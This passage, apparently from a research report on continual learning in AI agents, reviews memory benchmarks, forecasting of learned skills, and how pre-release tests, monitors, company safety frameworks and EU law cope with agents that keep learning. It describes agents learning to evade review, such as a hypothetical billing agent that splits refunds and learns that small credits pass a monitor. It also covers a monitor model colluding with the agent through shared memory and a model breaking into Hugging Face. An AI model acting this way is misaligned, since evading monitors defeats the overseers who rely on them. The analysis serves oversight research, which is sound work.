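Each task requires two runs, so the operator needs about 117 runs instead of 340. The operator can also do them all in one day and choose the kinds of task, so a skill needed once a month in ordinary work can be tested 58 times. The saving is smaller if the model's result on the same task often changes by chance.

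### Continual-ARC

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) introduces a benchmark that compares agents with and without memory on puzzles from the first version of the ARC test. Each puzzle has a hidden rule that turns one coloured grid into another, and the agent has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

The agent works through a fixed sequence of 200 puzzles, in which each of 25 rules appears eight times. A rule may return after a few puzzles or after more than a hundred, always with a new grid, so the agent can reuse a saved rule but not a saved answer. Each rule has a label that the agent can use to look up what it knows. On each puzzle, the agent may request up to eight worked examples and make up to eight wrong attempts, with a one-point penalty for each. The penalty for an unsolved puzzle is the full budget of 16 points.

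After the sequence, the researchers freeze the agent's memory and give it two tests. One has 100 new grids for the 25 known rules, and the other has 100 puzzles with rules the agent hasn't met. A second agent plays the same puzzles, but the researchers wipe everything it has saved before each one. The share of cost saved is

S = (U_reset − U) / U_reset

where U is the average cost with memory and U_reset is the average cost for the wiped agent. If the wiped agent spends 8 points per puzzle and the other spends 6, the memory has saved 25%.

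Most of the tests used two models, Qwen3.5-9B and the more capable GLM-5.3 Flash, in a scaffold called prime-agent. For comparison, simpler programs saved either only the worked examples or one tested computer program for each rule. The table gives results from the first run.

| Model and method | Saved on known rules | Saved on new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, scaffold's own memory | −1% | −1% |
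| Qwen, saved examples | 37% | −1% |
| Qwen, one saved program per rule | 65% | 3% |
| Qwen, trained weights | 57% | 29% |
| GLM, scaffold's own memory | 12% | 0% |
| GLM, saved examples | 44% | −2% |
| GLM, one saved program per rule | 81% | 5% |
| GLM, scaffold told to save programs | 74% | 7% |

With the scaffold's own memory, both models did worse than a program that kept a list of examples. GLM did much better when the researchers told it to write, test and store a program for each rule, so it could already learn the rules but had not been storing what it needed. On new rules, only training Qwen's weights to imitate GLM's moves gave a saving clearly above zero. Notes and programs, the easiest forms of memory to inspect, helped almost entirely with rules the agents had already met.

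Part of Qwen's gain from training came from learning to use the prime-agent scaffold. Without training, it solved 18 of the 100 new puzzles in that scaffold and 31 in a much simpler setup, so the copy without memory was a weak baseline. With training, it solved 47 to 52, more than it had solved untrained in either setup, so it had also become better at the puzzles. An operator who runs such a comparison should check that the copy without memory isn't doing badly for a reason unrelated to the skill being tested.

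GLM had saved 106 entries, including a rule for each of the 25 puzzle types. The scaffold chose at most six entries to show at the start of each puzzle, before it had information about which puzzle was coming. GLM received the right rule on only 40 of the 154 occasions when it was available. On those 40, GLM solved every puzzle and used 10.6% of the budget. On the other 114, it used 23.7%, close to the wiped agent's 24.7%. The two groups may have differed in puzzle difficulty, but the gap suggests that the rules were good and the scaffold usually failed to show GLM the one it needed.

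Other scaffolds left evidence that would have misled an operator. When asked to save anything useful, a scaffold called openclaw, running GPT-6 Luna, wrote between 47 and 84 notes per run, many labelled with a puzzle type. In the surviving logs, it read such a note on only one of 329 later occasions. Another scaffold, hermes-agent, loaded its skill files on nearly every returning puzzle, but the files contained mostly general advice and made no measurable difference to the cost. An operator who counted notes would have overestimated what openclaw had learned, and one who relied on a log of retrievals would have overestimated what hermes-agent had learned.

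The benchmark also shows why both copies should run at the same time. After the first run, the company serving GLM changed how it ran the model but kept its name and version. Lenton and colleagues noticed because the model began to produce text much faster. When they compared all three runs to the wiped agent from before the change, the agent told to save programs appeared to save 10% on new rules. The saving was 1% when they compared each run to a wiped agent from the same week.

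Small gains took a lot of testing to establish. On known rules, GLM's saving with the scaffold's own memory was 12% in the first run, which was within the range of chance. The second and third runs each showed a clear saving, and over all three runs it was 25%, with a 95% interval of 17% to 33%. An operator who ran the test only once might therefore have missed it. On new rules, the saving was about 8%, and none of the three runs was enough on its own to show it. Establishing it took 62 passes through the 100 puzzles, counting those by the wiped agent.

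Lenton and colleagues work at Unify, a company that builds agent systems. Most of their results come from fairly small models, and they expect that stronger models may be better at selecting what to save.

### Other tests of learning from experience

Working agents learn messier things than grid puzzles, such as the layout of an unfamiliar database. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests this and five other kinds of work, including software engineering and sales forecasting. In the database task, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table names and inconsistent price formats, and it scores higher if it needs fewer queries. Partway through, the researchers rename tables and change formats, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

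Asawa and colleagues compared each system's performance with its accumulated experience to its performance when it started fresh on every question, then divided the difference by the largest possible gain. The best result was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the context window. The same model with a notepad gained 18.2% but scored only 3.5% on overall performance, compared with 22.3% for the version with its whole history. A system can therefore learn a lot and still be a poor choice for the job. Newer models may learn more.

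Memory can also lower an agent's performance after first improving it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* reports an experiment in which an agent using Mem0 answered the same 50 questions after different amounts of experience. It scored 7.1 points higher than the copy without memory after 64 training conversations, but 10.4 points lower after 128 and 13.9 points lower after 256. *Hippo* (2026) finds the same kind of failure in agents that keep adding to their memory without reorganising it. An operator who ran the Mem0 comparison only after 64 conversations would have reported a new skill and missed the later decline.

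Luck in the early tasks also affects results, because it changes what the agent saves. Ye and colleagues ran two published memory methods three times under identical conditions. In 17 of 24 cases, results varied more between runs than they did for an agent without memory. On one set of 180 tasks, the gap between the best and worst runs was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 points with a method called ReasoningBank. Task order also mattered. ReasoningBank raised success by 1.5 points in the usual order, which begins with easier tasks, but that gain could have been due to chance. In shuffled orders, success fell by 4.5 points.

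A developer choosing between memory methods therefore needs to run the full learning process several times with each. An operator who wants to know what one deployed agent has learned needs to test only that agent's memory store, repeating the test enough times to average out the model's randomness.

### Whether overseers can judge the evidence

None of these studies tested whether overseers could tell that an agent had gained a skill by reading the logs and files they would normally have. Someone may have run such an experiment, but without its results it is unclear how often a careful reviewer would be right.

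*PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It tested personal assistant agents on 204 tasks, with saved memory on and off. All seven models run in a scaffold called Hermes scored higher with memory, by 0.13 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also scored the traces, for example on whether the agent had saved the relevant fact, read it later, and replaced it when it changed.

Hermes and nanobot, another scaffold, both gained 0.13 from memory when running the same model. Hermes had an evidence score of 0.64, while nanobot scored 0.57 because its records less consistently showed it saving something and then reading it. The difference is modest, but it means equal improvements can leave different amounts of evidence. Xue and colleagues say their score measures whether the traces fit an expected route, not whether that route caused the gain. The scorers also knew in advance what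 the agent was supposed to learn, but an operator looking for an unexpected skill would not.

A direct test would use many agents, some whose memory improved their performance and some whose memory looked equally convincing but had no effect. Reviewers would try to identify the agents that had improved by examining their memory stores and logs, without seeing how each agent performed with and without its memory. If they picked out 80% of the agents that had improved and 40% of those that hadn't, a positive judgement would have a likelihood ratio of 2. Researchers could repeat the test with logs recorded on default settings to measure how much the content those settings leave out affects the reviewers' accuracy.

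### Forecasting what a system might learn

All the methods described so far detect a skill after the agent has gained it. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose that evaluators also assess, before release, what a system could learn, and then predict how each deployed copy's skills will develop.

Evaluators would build "trajectory elicitation sandboxes," in which many copies of a system each go through a long series of simulated sessions. The evaluators could write the inputs themselves, use simulated users who react to what the system does, or let the system choose its own next step. At intervals they would pause each copy's learning, test it, and let it resume. The results would show which abilities and tendencies the system can develop, and how often each one develops.

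A company might run 100 copies of the billing agent through a simulated year of complaints and count how many learned to split refunds to avoid review. If none did, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, since at that rate there is about a 5% chance that none of the 100 copies would learn it. If 1,000 customers each had their own copy, a 3% rate would mean about 30 copies splitting refunds.

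The sandbox would also supply training data for a predictive monitor. Each example would pair a system's state and its next inputs with the abilities it later had. After release, the monitor would estimate, for example, the probability that a copy will pass some threshold of ability within the next 50 sessions. It should also report the uncertainty of its estimates and warn when a copy becomes hard to predict. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a model by Bigelow and colleagues that predicts how a language model's behaviour shifts as evidence builds up in its context window. Forecasting the effects of storage and weight changes in this way is still a proposal.

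They concede that it may not work for some systems, because small differences could grow. In a chaotic system such as the weather, two almost identical states move apart exponentially. If the difference between two copies doubles every session, a difference of 0.1% becomes about 100% after ten sessions. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only ten more sessions. In an agent, the difference might begin when one copy saves a note that the other doesn't.

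Feedback loops make a system's learning harder to predict, because its behaviour affects the inputs it receives next. If one copy settles refunds quickly, customers may bring it harder problems, and it will learn from those. Feedback can also make a habit harder to lose when users reward it. A system may have several such stable patterns of behaviour, and a sandbox test could miss one that starts with unusual inputs. An attacker could search for those inputs, and a system that detected the sandbox might behave differently there.

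One pair of diverging runs is enough to show that a system is sensitive to small differences, but no number of similar runs can rule out such sensitivity. The wider spread between runs that Ye and colleagues found with memory is consistent with it but doesn't show exponential growth. The gaps they measured between runs under the same conditions were about 10 points or less.

Pacchiardi and colleagues say that how severe these problems are is an empirical question, and they want evaluators to start with today's systems. They also suggest designing systems that are easier to predict. A developer could use learning rules that make small differences shrink, limit how far a copy's experience can extend beyond the range of a reliable forecast, or pause and undo learning when the monitor's confidence drops. They acknowledge that it may be impossible to build a general-purpose system that learns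 from use and avoids these problems entirely.

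## Safety rules and monitors that assume learning will be seen

No one can yet reliably predict what each copy of a learning agent will be able to do, so developers and regulators rely on safeguards triggered by observable events, such as the appearance of a new model, a long training run or a suspicious message. None of these occurs when the billing agent saves its refund procedure.

### Tests before release

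A snapshot evaluation assumes that nothing important changes until the next version. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a process in which a developer gives a model to a government institute, the institute tests it and reports on it, and the same model goes to users. The report applies to the model people use only because that is the model the institute tested.

This assumption still partly holds when a system learns within a session. When the billing agent handles its twentieth complaint of the day, the previous nineteen can affect its response, and a test made of single questions would miss that effect. But evaluators also use long conversations and agent tasks, as Pacchiardi and colleagues note, and the context window limits how much the system can learn in one session. If evaluators choose the right tasks, a test that fills the window with realistic work can therefore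 cover a good part of what the system might learn in a session.

An external store has no such limit. Evaluators would normally test the billing agent with an empty notes folder or one they had filled themselves. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* cites an argument by Alex Mallen that evaluators could make an artificial memory as large as a real one, but would struggle to reproduce the chains of cause and effect in a real one, where one note leads the agent to try something and the result leads to another note. In the earlier example, the agent could split refunds to avoid review only because it had two particular notes, possibly written months apart, so an evaluator would have had to think of both.

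Testing deployed copies at regular intervals avoids this guesswork, but Pacchiardi and colleagues consider testing after every change infeasible when a system changes often and differently for each user. If 1,000 customers each have a copy that saves one note a day, there are 1,000 new systems to test every day.

The tests would also have to cover skills that nobody meant to develop. In one of Pacchiardi and colleagues' examples, a coding system helping a security researcher gets better at legitimate work and, as a side effect, becomes skilled in attack techniques.

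### Whether memory already breaks the test

A post by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative distinguishes weight updates from memory and document retrieval, which only change what the model looks up. Its example is CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant that refuses to write malware when evaluators test it. In one version, CodeBot updates its weights whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. After six months, it has learned attack techniques from security researchers. It also refuses less often, because users who objected to a refusal usually had a good reason.

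Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that memory and in-context learning already break the test. They cite studies in which models became less capable or easier to talk out of their safety rules during a single long session. The two sides are closer than this suggests, since Fazl Barez wrote the Oxford post and also co-wrote the Pacchiardi paper, which cites the post as an accessible account of the problem.

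Much of the disagreement is about what a test result describes. A frozen model is a fixed function of its input, and a memory changes only which inputs it receives. If evaluators could test every possible input, their results would cover every possible memory. In practice they test a tiny sample, and a growing memory leads to inputs unlike any in that sample. A weight update changes the function itself, so even results from testing every input would go out of date.

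The evidence favours Pacchiardi and colleagues on whether test results become outdated. In the simulated bank, Claude's store more than quadrupled Mistral Large's success rate without changing Mistral's weights, and a test without the store would have missed the improvement.

The Oxford distinction is more useful for deciding what to do next. An operator who empties the store gets back the system that the evaluators tested, and can use a hash to confirm that the weights haven't changed. A developer that updates weights can also restore a saved copy, but can't reliably remove one bad lesson while keeping the rest.

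### Monitors set up for the released system

Besides tests, companies use monitors that read an agent's inputs, outputs or reasoning while it works. Developers decide what these monitors should flag by studying the system before release. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that this approach depends on the system not changing afterward. If the system learns and its reasoning changes, a chain-of-thought monitor may flag things the system has learned to do correctly and miss new kinds of failure.

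Suppose the internet provider's monitor flags any session in which the agent closes an invoice and then files a credit. The agent did this once in 1,000 complaints during testing, so the rule should produce about one alert a month. After the agent learns its procedure, it does this for most double payments, which make up 2% of complaints. The monitor then produces nearly 20 alerts a month. Almost all of them are harmless, so staff may switch the rule off. The monitor would then miss cases where the agent closes an invoice it should have left open.

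The agent can also learn from the monitor. If a monitor blocks a credit of $80 and allows one of $45, the agent may note that small credits go through. It can do this without intending to evade review, because the note records what worked. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* warns that an agent that learns from a monitor's verdicts is in effect training to get past the monitor.

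One remedy in the post is to withhold any update until the monitor has approved the output that led to it. This is simple with a text store, because the software can delay saving the note. It doesn't help within the session, where the blocked attempt is still in the context window and the agent can act on it straight away.

A monitor may also need the information the agent has. Without the agent's notes, a second model reviewing its work might see five small credits and no reason to connect them. Access to the notes gives the monitor a better chance of connecting the credits, but the notes can then influence the monitor too. One concern raised in the post is that an untrustworthy model acting as monitor could use shared memory to coordinate with the agent it is supposed to check.

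Some filters should continue to work. Pacchiardi and colleagues would keep input and output filters for things that learning doesn't affect, such as toxic language. A $500 limit on refunds should also continue to work, because the amount can be checked without knowing how the agent arrived at it.

Monitors that read activations may also keep working fairly well with a frozen model, because saving a note does not change the weights that produce the activations. No study described here has tested this, and the contents of a store could still lead to activations unlike those used to build the monitor.

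OpenAI now uses such monitors widely. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that its classifiers sample every token and aim to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, which takes about 20% more computing power. They weren't running on the model that broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what that model could do. If a developer turns on a safeguard only after recognising a dangerous skill, the safeguard fails when the skill goes unrecognised. OpenAI has since made the monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning on every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, so it no longer depends on the company noticing a particular skill first.

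### The last-mover advantage

Developers currently make the final lasting change to a model, before people use it. Pretraining may teach it something harmful, but later safety training can teach it to refuse. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this the last-mover advantage and argues that continued learning removes it, because the system then keeps learning from use after its safety training.

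The argument also applies to filtering training data. A developer can leave dangerous biology texts out of pretraining. A frozen model could still read such a text in its context window, but it can absorb and combine only so much in one session. An agent with lasting memory could build up the missing knowledge over many sessions, and a malicious user could supply it in pieces that each look harmless. This would be harder to catch than fine-tuning a model on the same material, because a fine-tuning service can check the whole dataset at once.

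In reply to its own argument, the post argues that the risks are much greater when updates are unreadable and can take the system arbitrarily far from the version that evaluators tested. If the agent stores what it learns as text, a filter can examine what the agent kept as well as what it saw. People can also review the notes and delete the memory if the agent has changed too much. The operator can therefore still undo what the agent learned, as long as the review takes place before the next session loads the notes, but the review comes too late for the session in which the learning happened.

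The strength of this reply depends on how well people can review a store. The audits described earlier failed when planted entries supported one another, and a reviewer who reads notes one at a time could easily approve both of the notes that led to the refund splitting. Deleting the whole store is more reliable, but for Claude Sonnet 5 in the simulated bank, it would have meant losing more than a third of the agent's successes. Many companies would probably delete a store only after something had gone wrong.

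A reset also can't erase copies that the operator doesn't know about. The post concedes that text memory is worse than weights in this respect, because an agent can spread what it has learned by copying a few files. No reset could have erased the instructions that agents left on a public website in the AISI incident.

### When companies test again

The leading AI companies publish frameworks for deciding when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger protection. These frameworks focus on a few areas, such as biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

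Early safety frameworks tied new tests to effective compute, a measure that combines training compute with improvements in training methods. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, called for new tests after a twofold increase, and Anthropic's after a fourfold increase. Google DeepMind's, from 2024, aimed for a test at every sixfold increase. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also set time intervals of about three months. Saving notes uses no training compute, so if an agent learned that way, only a time interval could have prompted a new test. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that nine of twelve company policies covered how often to test, while seven covered elicitation.

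The current texts put less weight on compute. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external release. When Google finishes further training on a later version, it checks for meaningful new capabilities or material improvements, and repeats the full assessment if these could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. A deployed agent that learns through its notes does not trigger this check, because no training run has ended. Google also monitors its models after release and could notice a new skill that way, but mainly if the skill contributes to an incident.

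Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic also reports on the risks of its models on a schedule, every three to six months, with an extra analysis when it publicly releases a significantly more capable model. Each report describes the risks as of a date up to 30 days before publication. If an agent gained a dangerous skill the day after that date, the next regular report could be about seven months away. That report would cover the skill only if Anthropic knew about it, and the store holding what the agent learned might be on a customer's computers. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical activities in its own AI development and have AI search them for problems, but that plan doesn't extend to customers' agents.

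OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closest to covering a new way of learning. Besides new models, it applies to significant changes in how the company deploys an existing one, such as allowing fine-tuning or adding major features. Adding long-term memory to a product could therefore lead to new tests, but the notes that each customer's agent then writes would not, since OpenAI has changed nothing further. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. Constantin reports that the company no longer considers it suited to the systems it is building.

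In a post, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests requiring developers to keep a deployed system within some measurable distance of its tested state and to retest it if it drifts too far. For an agent with a text store, the distance could be the difference between its performance with and without the store, though someone would have to choose the tasks and run them often. The initiative also proposes that evaluation reports state how long their results should remain valid.

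### What counts as a change under EU law

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for high-risk systems. A single agent can fall under both, for example if a company uses a general-purpose model to screen job applicants.

| Rule | What sets it off | Would a saved note do so? |
|---|---|---|
| Model presumed to pose systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ operations of training compute | No |
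| Company that modifies a model becomes its provider | Modification uses more than a third of the original training compute | No |
| New assessment of a high-risk system | Substantial modification | Possibly |
| Exemption for systems that continue to learn | Provider described the change in advance | Depends on the description |

The first two rules measure training. Under 2025 European Commission guidelines, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵ operations.

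An agent's ordinary work does not count toward this limit because it is use of the model, not training. Even if it did count, the agent would not come near the limit. A model with 100 billion active parameters performs roughly 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so a billion tokens would take about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, or one 50,000th of the limit.

The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk. The factors it can consider include how well the model adapts to new tasks and which tools it can use, so the Act gives some weight to a model's ability to learn. But this decision about a model doesn't require anyone to notice what a particular agent has learned.

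The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further, because companies that sign it agree to update their report on a model if the case for accepting the risk no longer holds. Its examples of possible causes include access to more tools and greater use of computing power when the model runs. This would cover many scaffold changes, provided the company learns of them.

Article 43(4) of the Act requires a high-risk system to undergo a new conformity assessment, the procedure for establishing that it meets the Act's requirements, after a substantial modification. A substantial modification is a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in its original assessment, and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Google's framework uses the same term for a different, internal test.

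Article 43(4) also says that a change in a system that continues to learn, or in its performance, is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation. This works well for narrow learning. For example, a provider could state that a credit-scoring system will adjust its weights every month within fixed limits, and explain how it will check that accuracy stays above 90%.

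It is less clear how the exemption applies to an agent that writes its own procedures. Suppose a hiring agent keeps notes on which applicants recruiters accept, and concludes that it should reject people with gaps in their careers. The provider wrote in its documentation that the agent "learns from recruiters' decisions". If that description is specific enough, the exemption could cover almost anything the agent learns. But if the provider has to describe each rule in advance, the exemption is of little use for this kind of agent. A sensible compromise would be for the provider to document limits on the results, such as the largest acceptable difference in rejection rates between men and women, and to test regularly whether the agent stays within them.

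Responsibility is also unclear. Under the Act, a deployer that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system can become its provider, with all of a provider's duties. In this example, the recruiters only did their jobs, the agent wrote the rule, and the provider supplied the memory feature. The Act doesn't settle whether the recruiters' employer has modified the system.

These questions arise only after someone notices the change. Article 72 makes this more likely by requiring providers to collect and analyse data on how their high-risk systems perform throughout their lifetime, so they can't just wait for a complaint. As with the logging duties described earlier, how well this works depends largely on whether the data include enough content to reveal what the agent has learned.

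The rules for high-risk systems are not yet in force. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

### When a safety margin can replace detection

A developer doesn't have to notice every gain in ability if it has left enough room for such gains in advance. In simplified form, the margin is large enough if

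tested capability + largest possible gain before the next test < dangerous level

Suppose a developer considers a system dangerous if it can solve 60 of 100 cyberattack tasks, and the system solves 35 in the developer's best test before release. If learning could add at most 15 tasks before the next test, the system would stay below the threshold even if the developer missed all of that learning. If learning could add 30, the system could reach 65 without anyone knowing.

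Companies try to raise the first term by testing models under favourable conditions. Google adds scaffolding, extra computation and other aids to its tests so that the results reflect the systems people will probably build. It also sets alert thresholds below the dangerous level, so that a model should trigger an alert before it could reach that level between assessments. Google acknowledges that outsiders may try much harder than it does to bring out a model's abilities, and that its tests should therefore be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone to try significantly harder than it does.

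In the scaffold comparisons described earlier, GPT-5 scored 12% in one scaffold and 46% in another. A developer that tested it only in the first, and allowed a margin of 20 points, would have expected at most 32%.

The second term, the largest possible gain, is harder to estimate. Anthropic's first policy had a sixfold buffer in effective compute, so the tests were supposed to flag a model well before it became dangerous. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one area to establish this buffer, and that its methods couldn't predict buffers with confidence. Some of its tests had also left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or choosing the best of several answers.

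Davidson, Denain and colleagues estimate that one good post-training enhancement left out of the tests could use up nearly all of a sixfold buffer, or exceed it. Nobody seems to have a comparable estimate for what an agent learns from its own notes.

A safety margin can replace detection when the developer knows which skill is dangerous and can measure it, the tests bring out at least as much ability as users will, and the gain from later learning has a credible upper limit. The developer must also test again before that limit stops being credible. These conditions are easiest to meet for learning within a session, because the context window limits the gain and the gain is lost when the session ends. They are harder to meet when the system has a memory store that grows for months and that other agents can add to.

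These rules are also hard to meet when a model is close to the dangerous level. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed release under basic protections if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. By February 2026, Anthropic found it increasingly hard to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for AI research, and the judgement had become more subjective than it wanted. Anthropic still concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but published a report on the risk of sabotage to avoid relying on that conclusion alone.

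Developers can instead assume that the system has the skill and protect against it from the start. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that Astra met the company's highest threshold for cyberattacks, "with the right tools and access". The company therefore applies stronger safeguards to the model in general, without waiting for evidence that a particular customer's copy has acquired the tools or learned to use them. Those safeguards may still be too weak if the system later learns much more than OpenAI expected.

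Neither approach covers a skill that no framework lists. No company has set a threshold for splitting refunds. The internet provider can still limit what the agent may do, such as by capping the credits it can issue without a person's approval at $100 per customer per month. If the payment system enforces the cap and the agent can't change it, the agent couldn't exceed it even if it learned to split refunds without anyone noticing.
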